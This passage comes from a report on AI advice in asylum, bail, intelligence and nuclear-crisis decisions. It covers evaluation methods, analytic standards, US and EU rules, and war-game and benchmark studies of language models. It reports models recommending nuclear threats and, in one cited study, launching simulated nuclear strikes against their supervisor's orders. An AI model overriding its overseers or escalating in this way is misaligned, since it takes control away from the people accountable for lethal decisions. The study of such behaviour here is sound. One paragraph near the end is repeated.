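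The numbers don't show which judge was right. The 5% judge may have refused many genuine refugees, or the 88% judge may have accepted many weak claims, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. An AI adviser that moved every judge to 5% would make the court consistent but possibly much worse. Consistency matters because similar cases deserve similar treatment, but accuracy needs to be tested separately.

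AI advice is easier to test in bail decisions because they partly depend on a prediction. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on New York City arrests from 2008 to 2013. They estimated that following its risk ranking could cut crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people in jail, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant failing to appear in court, the risk New York judges were supposed to consider. Judges had released almost half of the 1% of defendants whom the model rated riskiest, and 56% of those released failed to appear.

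AI advice on whom to jail before trial is hard to evaluate because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Suppose judges release 70 of 100 people and 14 of them, or 20%, fail to appear. A model might recommend releasing ten of the other 30. If those ten resemble the people already released, two will fail to appear. But if the judges jailed them because of something they saw in the courtroom that isn't in the data, six might fail to appear.

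Kleinberg and colleagues partly got around this by comparing judges. Cases reached New York judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The researchers took the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known, and had the model choose which of them to jail until its overall jailing rate matched that of a stricter judge. The model did better than the stricter judge. This is fairly convincing evidence about which additional defendants to jail, but it can't show what would happen if the model released people whom even lenient judges had jailed.

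A good prediction may also achieve much less when it is given to a decision-maker as advice. Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (Stevenson, 2018) found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Studies like this therefore provide more support for testing AI advice than for adopting it.

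### The EU's high-risk categories

The AI Act's high-risk list covers uses in all three fields.

| Field | High-risk uses include | Limits of the category |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum and migration | Helping authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence, including how reliable the evidence is | Applies only where EU and national law permit the use |
| Courts | Helping judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case | Excludes purely administrative work, such as anonymising judgments |
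| Welfare | Assessing whether people qualify for essential benefits, or granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them | Covers use by public authorities or on their behalf |

The provider of such a system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. Public bodies that use one must assess its effect on fundamental rights and generally tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Data protection law still applies, including Article 22 as the court interpreted it in SCHUFA.

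If the Home Office's tools were used in an EU country, the Act would address several of the complaints about them. For example, applicants would normally learn about the AI. But the exemption for preparatory tasks might cover a summary, and the duty to inform people doesn't guarantee them a copy of it. The welfare category covers reclaiming benefits, the stage where the Dutch and Australian schemes did most of their harm. But the Act doesn't cap the debt, so a country would still need a fair benefits law.

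### What a fair trial would measure

A fair test of AI advice would randomly decide which cases get it. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge saw a risk score in some randomly selected cases but not others. Imai and colleagues (2023) found that the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. The score's supporters and critics had both expected a larger effect, and only a randomized comparison could show that they were probably wrong about that court.

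In an asylum trial, some caseworkers would get the AI summary and others only the transcript. A third group should get the transcript with a good index and search function, because the barristers are right that the Home Office should compare its tool with simpler alternatives. All three groups should have the same targets. Otherwise, differences caused by extra time might be attributed to the tool.

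Faulty summaries would have to stay in the trial, because dealing with them is part of a caseworker's job. To protect applicants, the Home Office could use closed files or have a panel review each live decision before it takes effect. The panel would read the whole file without knowing which tool the caseworker had used, and record any decisive facts the caseworker missed.

The main result should be separate counts of wrong refusals and wrong grants. Appeals are a poor substitute for the panel because people who receive asylum don't appeal, which leaves a gap like the missing outcomes of defendants in jail. The trial should also report errors by nationality, language and type of claim, partly to detect selective adherence. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) warns that summarising interviews with people whose first language isn't English adds a risk of misinterpretation.

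A trial has to be much larger than the pilot to detect serious effects. If 6% of decisions are wrong without the tool, detecting a rise to 8% would take roughly 2,550 cases in each group, assuming the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of finding the difference. That is a lot for a panel to read, but a rise of two percentage points would mean 20 more wrong decisions in every 1,000, and some of those would send people back to danger.

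The trial could measure consistency by having several caseworkers decide the same closed file, half of them with the summary. More agreement should count as an improvement only if it is on the answer the panel considers right, because caseworkers could also agree on a wrong answer if they all missed the detention.

Finally, the trial should test whether the people affected can correct the advice. Ji argues that the person subject to the decision needs room to understand and question it, so it isn't enough to ask whether the official judges well with AI support. A random half of applicants could receive the summary in their own language before the decision. Researchers would count the omissions these applicants found, the corrections the panel considered important, and the times the caseworker changed her mind as a result.

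## AI advice in intelligence analysis

A president can rarely check an intelligence assessment against personal knowledge, whereas an asylum applicant could correct an AI summary of his own interview. Protection against bad AI advice therefore depends heavily on how analysts reason and write before an assessment reaches the president. US intelligence agencies have had common rules for analysts' reasoning and writing since 2007.

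### The standards an assessment must meet

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies, and its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), applies to all of them. The directive instructs analysts to be objective, timely and independent of politics, and to use all available sources. It also sets nine more detailed "tradecraft" standards. ODNI last approved the directive in June 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*.

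One of the directive's nine standards gives words of probability fixed meanings. "Likely" and "probably" mean 55–80%, "very likely" means 80–95% and "roughly even chance" means 45–55%. Confidence describes how good the evidence and reasoning are, so an analyst can have high confidence in a judgement that something is unlikely. The directive forbids giving a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, to keep readers from confusing the two.

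Here is an invented assessment that tries to meet the standards:

> Country X will probably close its main port to foreign ships within a month. In June we called a closure unlikely, but we now have an intercepted call in which a port official mentioned a closure order, and satellite images of barriers stacked near the entrance. We have only moderate confidence, because the official may not know what the government has decided. We assume the government can manage without imported fuel for several weeks. The barriers may instead be for repairs, which would be more likely if dredging ships arrived. A closure would delay a third of our ally's grain imports.

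A language model that drafted or edited this paragraph could fail any of the nine standards.

| Standard | In the assessment | How a language model could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the quality of sources | Doubts about what the official knows | Counts several reports of one call as separate sources |
| Express uncertainty | "Probably", with confidence stated separately | Changes "probably" to "may", which has no fixed meaning |
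| Separate evidence, assumptions and judgements | "We assume" marks the point about fuel | Turns "an official mentioned an order" into "Country X has ordered" |
| Analyse alternatives | Repairs, and a sign that would support them | Offers only alternatives that are easy to dismiss |
| Be relevant to the reader | The ally's grain | Adds consequences that would be true of any port |
| Argue clearly and logically | The main judgement comes first | Gives fluent reasons that don't support the conclusion |
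| Explain changes of judgement | The new evidence since June | Misses the June assessment or misreports it |
| Be accurate | An event and a deadline that readers can check | Hedges until no outcome could prove it wrong |
| Use visual information where it helps | A map could show the barriers | Draws them at the wrong entrance |

Mistakes about sources are especially hard to see in a finished draft. Suppose analysts would have given a closure a 20% chance before the call, and such a call is four times as likely if a closure is coming than if it isn't. The call raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, or a 50% chance. But an ally's report and a newspaper story based on a leak might both come from the same call. A model that treated all three as independent would multiply the original odds by 64 (4 × 4 × 4) and arrive at 94%, which changes the judgement from "roughly even chance" to "very likely". Every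 citation in the draft would be genuine, so an analyst who opened all three would still have to ask where each source got its information.

The CIA wants its AI "coworkers" to compare drafts with the standards. Software should be good at noticing when a draft offers no alternative or uses a forbidden combination of confidence and likelihood. It is much harder to tell from a draft whether the analyst left out the best alternative. A draft that passes the automatic check may also get less attention from a human editor.

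Human analysts fail these standards too. In February 2026 the CIA's director ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports, according to the CIA (2026). The President's Intelligence Advisory Board had identified them after reviewing hundreds of reports from the previous decade, and an internal review agreed that they fell short, including on independence from politics. An agency should therefore compare AI-assisted drafts with the drafts its analysts produce, rather than with the directive's ideal.

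### AI as a co-author

A researcher inside the US intelligence community argues in a June 2026 research note, which gives her own view and not official policy, that existing standards are inadequate for generative AI. She writes that earlier technology, such as better sensors and faster computers, mostly gave analysts more data, and people still formed and debated the hypotheses. Generative AI suggests hypotheses, finds patterns and builds a narrative, and it can do so again each time the analyst returns to the problem. In her view, this makes it a co-author of the analysis, and the analyst increasingly judges an account that the AI has put together.

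AI advice to analysts is a form of upstream influence, with some consequences particular to intelligence work. Junior analysts learn by arguing over drafts with more experienced colleagues, and they may do less of that if a model answers their questions. Models may also tend to give mainstream interpretations, whereas agencies deliberately encourage dissent because the mainstream view has sometimes been badly wrong.

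She makes five recommendations:

1. Analysts should mark which parts of a product came from AI and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should emphasise or require dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured methods of reasoning.
3. They should use several models together with human judgement, so that everyone doesn't converge on the same answer.
4. They should train analysts to recognise invented facts, bias and overconfidence.
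5. They should keep audit logs, validate AI outputs and investigate whether AI contributed to mistaken assessments.

The note presents an argument and does not measure what happens to analysts who use AI. Part of its support, a language model's answer that it cannot generate new knowledge, is weak because a model's description of itself is poor evidence of what it can do. The co-author argument doesn't depend on that answer, because a system can steer an analyst's reasoning whether or not the system itself reasons.

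Marking AI's contribution is hard because, after an hour of discussion with a model, an analyst may not know which ideas were hers. Audit logs are probably the most useful of the five, since a reviewer could use them to see when a hypothesis first appeared and whether it came from the analyst or the model.

### Telling decision-makers about uncertainty

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, studied how much ministers and senior officials should be told about the AI behind an intelligence assessment. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, the country's signals intelligence agency, commissioned the study. For *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) held interviews and focus groups with 30 participants. They also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials responded to a fictional election security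 problem using invented outputs from a plausible classification system.

The officials examined AI-based findings much more sceptically than they usually do other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. They would have used its output to start an investigation, but not as the only basis for a high-stakes action, and they wanted confirmation from sources they could interpret. All of them were uncomfortable with systems whose workings nobody could explain, though only a minority asked for technical details. The officials knew researchers were watching, which may have made them more careful than they would be on a busy day.

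Participants in the study generally thought a finished assessment seldom needs to say more than that AI contributed to it. The analyst remains responsible for examining error rates and taking them into account. Mentioning a tool can also lead some readers to give its findings extra weight and others to dismiss them. Hughes and colleagues propose simplifying the technical information in stages. Analysts would start with measures such as error rates and the origin of the training data, reduce these to the model's accuracy and past consistency, and then combine those into a single "statistical confidence" rating to help them word the assessment.

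A single rating is practical for a minister with ten minutes to read, but a model's general accuracy can be very different from the chance that a particular finding is right. Suppose a system correctly classifies 95% of foreign-run accounts and 95% of ordinary ones. Among 10,000 accounts, 100 of them foreign-run, it would flag 95 foreign-run accounts and 495 ordinary ones, so only 16% of its flags would be right. A minister who heard "95% accurate" might think a flagged account was almost certainly foreign-run, but the US directive's term for a 16% chance is "very unlikely". The analyst has to do this calculation before choosing the words, using a realistic estimate of how common foreign-run accounts are.

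The study also recommends standard terms for describing AI's limitations, optional expert briefings before major decisions, more technical detail for those who ask, training for analysts and decision-makers, and formal accreditation of AI systems. But it warns that avoiding AI also carries risk. UK standards require comprehensive assessments, so an agency that refuses a tool that could find relevant material may breach them. The American directive's requirement to use all available sources could support the same argument.

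Hughes and colleagues expected decision-makers to ask for less assurance as AI became familiar. The tools are now more familiar. ExecutiveBiz's *Agentic AI Use Cases in the IC* reports that all 18 US intelligence agencies use Osiris, a CIA system that summarises public sources, and that the Defense Intelligence Agency has put a language model called ChatDIA on a top-secret network. But familiarity is a poor reason to ask for less assurance, because an official's good experiences with a chatbot at home are not evidence of how well her agency's model handles a deceptive source.

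### Strategic surprise and forecasting contests

Warning of an attack is perhaps an intelligence agency's most important task, and the hardest to get right. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), Joel Brenner, a former inspector general of the National Security Agency, argues that AI cannot end strategic surprise.

The data an AI system needs may not exist. Before the Cuban missile crisis, a political disagreement in Washington kept U-2 spy planes away from Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that the Soviet Union had not placed offensive missiles there, reasoning that it had never done anything like that before. An AI system trained on past events would tend to make the same mistake. Opponents can also plant false information, which AI makes cheaper to produce.

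Leaders may also ignore a good warning. In 1973 Israel's head of military intelligence was certain that Egypt would not cross the Suez Canal, despite ample evidence that it intended to. Governments react to each other, so moving troops to meet an expected attack may lead the attacker to wait or go elsewhere. Brenner also cites a paradox named after the strategist Michael Handel. An attack that looks too risky to attempt gets little attention from the defender, which makes it less risky.

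These are good reasons to think that surprise will continue, but they don't show that agencies with AI will be surprised as often as agencies without it, since the historical failures were all human. Brenner would probably accept this, because he favours adopting AI as quickly as possible and thinks even a few extra hours of warning are valuable.

Forecasting contests offer some evidence that AI could reduce surprise. An AI system has won a seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. On Metaculus, a public website, forecasters give probabilities for future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. The win is strong evidence that AI can compete with people at this kind of prediction, and it counts somewhat against Brenner's claim that AI's predictive judgement faces "severe practical limits". But contest questions differ from the ones that matter most to an intelligence agency.

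In a forecasting contest, the organisers have already written the question, including the event, the deadline and how they will settle the answer. Brenner recalls that in 1941 senior US officers refused to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too unlikely. A superb forecaster would not have helped if nobody had asked about Pearl Harbor. An AI system could generate thousands of possible attacks to consider, but analysts would have to decide which of them deserved their time and the use of spy planes.

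Contest forecasters also work mostly from public information that nobody has designed to deceive them. An attacker hides real preparations and stages false ones. If attackers learn which signs an agency's model relies on, they can produce reassuring ones. The outcome of a secret question may also stay secret for decades, or forever if a warning prevents the attack.

A forecaster who never gives warning can get a better average score than one who does. Suppose two forecasters estimate the chance that a country will be attacked in each of 100 months, and an attack comes in one of them. Forecaster A says 1% every month. Forecaster B says 10% in the quiet months and 30% in the month of the attack. On the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between forecast and outcome, so that lower is better, A gets 0.0099 and B gets 0.0148. But only B's forecast rose before the attack, and a defence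 minister might prefer B for that reason, even though B exaggerated the danger in quiet months, which does real harm.

Agencies could learn more by running their own forecasting contest, in which analysts with AI, analysts without it and the AI alone forecast the same live questions from the same classified material. Someone outside the team would keep the forecasts sealed until the outcomes were known. Old cases are a poor substitute because a language model's training data probably includes their outcomes, such as how the 1973 war began. The agency should also score how long before a surprise each group raised its estimate, and how many false alarms it gave.

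### The US rules of 2024 and what remains of them

In October 2024 the Biden administration issued detailed rules for AI in national security systems. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024) prohibited agencies from using AI to:

- target or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, or unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
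- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- infer someone's religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or politics from biometric data alone, or infer emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- make the final decision on someone's immigration status, including asylum
- estimate civilian casualties before a strike without rigorous testing and trained oversight
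- remove people from actions critical to a president's decisions on nuclear weapons
- distribute intelligence reports based solely on AI outputs without a warning that lets readers recognise this.

The last rule allowed reports written entirely by AI, as long as readers were told that AI had written them. Using AI as the sole means of producing finished analysis also counted as "high-impact". Before using it this way, an agency had to weigh the benefits against the risks, test the system in realistic conditions, train its operators and take steps against automation bias. The rule was still in force in April 2026, when Semafor reported that the CIA had created a report without human involvement. Under the rule, that report needed a warning if the agency sent it to readers.

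The word "solely" left the same gap as it does in European data protection law. If an analyst had accepted an AI-written key judgement and added a sentence of her own, the report would no longer have rested solely on AI. Most AI advice in intelligence is likely to be mixed in this way, so the warning would have been missing where readers most needed to know how the work was divided between analyst and AI.

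In June 2026 President Trump replaced Biden's memorandum with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum also rescinds "associated guidance", which presumably includes the framework, since officials wrote it to carry out Biden's memorandum. Agencies must now give their staff the most advanced models "without delay", and commanders and agency heads are held responsible for protecting civil liberties. The new memorandum has no list of prohibited uses like the old one, but it forbids using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct unlawful surveillance.

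It also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, by early September. The policy should follow the rules for civilian agencies as far as is appropriate, so testing and impact assessments may return for high-impact uses. In August, ODNI was still working on its own policy blueprint and standards for AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Inside ODNI's Push to Modernize IC Technology*. Unless the new policy restores the warning rule, agencies have lost the one requirement written specifically for AI-generated intelligence reports.

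Directive 203 is a partial replacement. It requires analysts to identify the sources and methodologies behind their judgements, and a model that produced a judgement is surely part of the methodology. But the directive never mentions AI, so an agency could read that duty narrowly and leave the model out.

Observers disagree about the change. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a US advocacy group, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the memorandum pays "lip service" to rights and gives agencies little guidance on protecting them. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the memorandum and an executive order on AI security from the same week as more cautious than the administration's first approach. Both can be right, since a government can become more careful about whether its AI systems are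 secure and reliable while removing specific protections for the people those systems affect.

Under the 2024 framework, an agency's chief AI officer could waive the safeguards for high-impact uses for up to a year at a time, but could not waive the prohibitions on certain uses. The officer had to inform the department head and the national security adviser of a waiver within three days. The Department of Homeland Security's new AI policy, which took effect in September 2026, lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including a prohibition. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objects in FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* that such a waiver needs no independent review, notice to Congress or expiry date.

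### The EU's national security exclusion

The intelligence services of EU member states have no EU-wide equivalent of the 2024 framework. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes national security from the Act's scope, mainly because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

The exclusion depends on what the system is used for, regardless of who uses it. If a company builds a translation system only for a spy service, the Act does not apply. If the police later use the same system in ordinary criminal cases, the Act applies. A company that sells a system for both purposes must comply with the Act, but the spy service's own use remains outside it.

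Some AI advice passes from national security work into other government decisions. A security service might use AI to rate an asylum applicant as a threat and send the rating to the immigration office, which refuses the claim because of it. The service's analysis is probably excluded from the Act, but the immigration office's decision is the kind of use the Act was meant to cover. The office would then have to explain a refusal based mainly on the output of a system it may not be allowed to examine. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply to both bodies, though a court may also see only part of the evidence.

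### Checking limits in secret

Agencies have good reasons for some of this secrecy. A rival who knew which subjects analysts rely on AI for most would know where to plant false material. But secrecy keeps information from most of the people who might notice a broken rule. Someone an AI system wrongly links to a terrorist group may never find out, and a minister can't tell from a polished paragraph whether an analyst or a model wrote it. Under the 2024 framework, agencies had to send their inventories of high-impact uses to the national security adviser, but they had to publish little more than the number of waivers and the names of any categories they added. Both that framework and the 2026 memorandum state that they create no rights anyone can enforce in court.

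Existing checks are mostly internal. Directive 203 requires each agency to review samples of its own analysis and ODNI to report findings to Congress. It also provides an ombuds to whom analysts can complain confidentially about bias or political pressure. A December 2025 law requires intelligence agencies to track how their AI systems perform, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602 ("Artificial intelligence development and usage by intelligence community")* (2025). These checks are useful, but an agency that has promised faster work from AI may not judge impartially whether the quality of that work has declined.

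An inspector general with full access could better check how analysts use AI advice. Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the House intelligence committee approved a bill that would give the intelligence community's inspector general new powers and create a chief AI officer for all the agencies. The inspector general's staff could pick finished reports at random and compare each with its sources and the complete log of the analyst's questions and the model's answers. They would look for missing warnings, single sources counted more than once and alternatives that the model never raised.

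The samples need not be large. If 5% of an agency's reports broke a warning rule, a random sample of 60 would contain at least one of them about 95% of the time. This works only if the logs are complete and the agency can't choose the sample. Estimating how often AI makes the analysis worse would take far more reports, because the reviewers would also need comparable reports written without AI.

The CIA's retractions are a precedent for having outside reviewers read hundreds of classified reports, but they also show why it matters who appoints the reviewers. The president appoints the advisory board that chose those 19 reports, so critics can question whether it looked equally hard for bias in every direction. A joint team from the inspector general's office and both parties' staff on the intelligence committees would be harder to dismiss. It could publish a few totals each year, such as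 the share of sampled reports with serious AI errors and the number of waivers in force, without revealing what any report was about.

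## AI advice in military and nuclear crises

Intelligence assessments help a president understand what is probably happening, but in a crisis she also has to decide how to respond, sometimes within hours. A language model will usually recommend a course of action if asked. Most nuclear-armed states have promised that people will control the use of nuclear weapons, but these promises don't settle how far AI may advise those people.

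### Pledges about decisions

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made such a promise in some form: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. The other two are Israel and North Korea. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) gives this count, citing the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*.

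A leader could keep this promise and still order a strike because an AI adviser recommended it. The promises' terms are also vague. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, reports that states have no shared understanding of "human control" or "human-in-the-loop".

### The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark

In August 2026 Jensen and colleagues, from the US think tank CSIS and the company Scale AI, published the largest test so far of what language models recommend on nuclear questions. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios based partly on research into real crises. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state must decide how far to escalate. The other 75 concern arms control, stopping another state's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers produced 9,514 prompts by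 varying which state the model advised and adding sentences to the scenarios. They ran each prompt five times on each of eight models and collected about 380,000 responses.

In the escalation scenarios, each model had to choose between no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat and nuclear use. The models chose a nuclear option in between 8% (ERNIE) and 23% (GLM) of their answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never chose it. A model that picked at random would have chosen a nuclear option 40% of the time, so all eight avoided them to some extent. Jensen and colleagues still worry that tools that suggest nuclear threats this readily could help make such threats seem normal.

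The models often changed their answers when the researchers repeated a question with the options in a different order. All five answers agreed on only 43% of escalation prompts.

| Model | All five answers the same | Some answers nuclear, others not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
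| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |

Developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

This inconsistency makes it easy for people to get the advice they want. If a model recommends a nuclear threat 20% of the time, an aide who asks five times has a 67% chance of getting that recommendation at least once, and could show the president only that answer.

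Gemini was the most consistent model and had the highest rates of both "no escalation" (58%) and nuclear use (1.9%), so a consistent model isn't necessarily a cautious one. The researchers ran every model at a temperature of 1, which allows a fair amount of randomness. A lower temperature would probably make the answers agree more, but it could also make a model give the same bad advice every time.

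### What changed the models' recommendations

How often the models chose nuclear options depended most on the state they were advising. Averaged across the models, nuclear options made up 31% of answers for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and about 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose them most often for North Korea, while the eighth, Claude, chose them more often for France and Pakistan.

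Some of these differences may reflect real strategy, so Jensen and colleagues don't call them bias. Pakistan, for example, threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller check, a quarter of the responses for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. But the differences could still mislead an American analyst who asks a model what North Korea will do next. If the model's answer reflects North Korea's public threats more than its intentions, the analyst may overestimate the danger and recommend a stronger response.

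Adding sentences to the prompts had smaller effects. One version of each escalation prompt said that the crisis endangered the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This raised the share of nuclear answers by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT and 4.1 for GLM, with no significant change for the other five. A version that mentioned a tactical strike, one with battlefield weapons, had a significant effect only on DeepSeek (5.4 points). The researchers always added the sentences about survival and the strike together, so their separate effects are unknown.

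A model's caution about escalation is also a poor guide to its advice on other nuclear questions. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the others. A defence ministry that tested a model only on crises could therefore be surprised by its advice on a treaty.

### The limits of multiple choice

In the escalation scenarios, the models had one option for showing restraint and four for threatening or using force. They had no option to call an ally, send a private message or wait for better intelligence, all of which a human adviser might suggest.

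To see how much the fixed options mattered, the researchers repeated a sample of prompts with "None of the above" added. Models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation responses and 14 of 24 arms-control responses, and all 14 arms-control alternatives proposed conditional cooperation. The two scholars who wrote the scenarios reviewed all 40 alternatives that the models proposed. In 28 cases, at least one of them matched the alternative to the model's usual answer. The fixed options therefore seem to capture most of a model's general leaning, but they leave out the conditions, which may be the most useful part of the advice.

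The benchmark also doesn't define correct answers or include human answers for comparison. It can show that GLM recommends nuclear threats more often than ERNIE, but not which model gives better advice or whether a group of generals would be more cautious than either.

### What the 95% in Payne's war games means

In *AI Arms and Influence*, published in February 2026, Payne had models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of themselves, for 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 available actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a number that the models couldn't see, with 125 for signalling that nuclear weapons were under consideration,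 450 for a limited nuclear strike and 1,000 for all-out war.

News reports often quote a figure of 95% from this study but differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to threats in its headline, while Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to actual use. Payne's paper gives 95% for both, or 20 of 21 games in each case.

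| What the paper counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Games in which both sides reached at least nuclear signalling | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Games in which at least one side reached 450 or higher | 20 of 21 (95%) |
| Individual sides that reached 450 or higher | 32 of 42 (76%) |
| Games that reached 850 or higher | 16 of 21 (76%) |

The second row, which Payne calls tactical nuclear use, probably overstates how often models used nuclear weapons. Two of the actions above 450 are threats, one to destroy cities (850) and one a final warning (950). The simulation also included random accidents, which sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one. Payne seems to report three strategic threats made before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If each came in a separate game that never had a strike, the number of games with a strike would be 17, or 81%. Every game included nuclear threats by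 at least one side, and most, though perhaps not 95%, included a nuclear strike.

These choices were also rarer than a count of games suggests. The 42 sides made about 650 choices in total. Payne lists 28 at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn, when the opponent's response could be observed. Even if every side had made one more on its final turn, the total would be 70, or about 11% of choices. One nuclear strike is enough for a catastrophe, but the models did not strike at every opportunity.

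Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but in the paper this figure covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere signals. For actions at 450 or higher, the paper gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

### A game that rewarded escalation

Payne found it alarming that no model ever chose any of the eight ways of giving ground, from a symbolic concession to surrender. But the rules explain at least part of this. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a side that gained enough territory won. Some of the scenarios also encouraged escalation. In one, the models read that the side that hesitated "faces total annihilation" and that success required "decisive nuclear action", so a model that escalated was partly following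 the instructions.

GPT-5.2 escalated much more under deadlines, reaching 450 or higher in all eight of its appearances with a deadline but only one of its six open-ended ones. Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole explanation. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always under a deadline. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases occurred when accidents escalated GPT-5.2's already extreme choices.

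The most useful result for anyone thinking about AI advice may be how differently two models responded to the same warning of an imminent enemy first strike. Claude pointed out that confidence in the intelligence was only moderate and began by returning its forces to their starting positions. In another game with the same scenario, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. The games had different opponents, so this isn't a clean comparison, but a president would want to know how an AI adviser tends to respond to such warnings.

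### Earlier games and simple remedies

*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes the best-known earlier study, by Rivera and colleagues (2024). A single model controlled eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days and chose from 27 kinds of action. The researchers tested GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2, GPT-4 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training. All five escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, but violent or nuclear actions were rare. The version without safety training escalated most.

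Those models are now several generations old, but newer ones had similar problems in a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which covered 12 models including GPT-4o and o1. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reports that some of them launched simulated nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning didn't solve the problem. This is a strong reason not to give a model control of a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about advice because an adviser doesn't control the weapon.

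Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model escalate less. They repeated the neutral version of Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran each setting ten times.

| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature of 1) | 6.37 | |
| Short summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
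| Temperature of 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider de-escalation first | 2.76 | 57% |

Both of the most effective changes take almost no effort. The instruction to consider de-escalation also reduced nuclear actions to zero in ten runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could still be as high as one run in four.

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results do show that a model's bad score in one of these games isn't fixed. But they tested only one model in one scenario, and they measured how much it escalated, not whether its nations achieved their goals. That matters because a state under attack doesn't always want the least forceful advice. And if one sentence can make a model much more cautious, another could presumably make it more aggressive, so whoever writes the instructions has a lot of influence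 over the advice.

### From playing a leader to advising one

In most of these games the model makes the decisions, whereas an adviser has to persuade someone else. A president can also consult her generals and diplomats and consider her own conscience. The models in Payne's games were playing characters, one of them an "unpredictable" leader with a high tolerance for risk. The same models might be more careful if asked for a sober assessment.

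People reject much of the bad advice they get. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8% of the time when identifying aircraft. If leaders did the same with a model that wrongly recommended a nuclear threat in 15 of 100 crises, they would make about one additional unwise threat per 100 crises. But handling a nuclear crisis is very different from identifying an aircraft. The rate could be much higher for a leader who has ten minutes and no way to check the advice, or much lower for one who knows what a nuclear threat might lead to.

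The rate could be much higher for a leader who has ten minutes to decide and no way to check the advice, or much lower for one who knows what a nuclear threat might lead to.

A model can also influence a leader who rejects its recommendation, for instance by leaving out the option of sending the other side a private message. The benchmark is closer to real advice than Payne's games because the model has to make a recommendation, but neither measured what a person did with the answer.

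Two rivals might also consult the same model. When Claude played itself in Payne's tournament, the game reached nuclear use on the fourth turn and ended on the seventh. GPT-5.2's game against itself lasted all 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. Each result comes from a single game, but they suggest that a model's effect on a crisis may depend on what is advising the other side.

### Are people more cautious?

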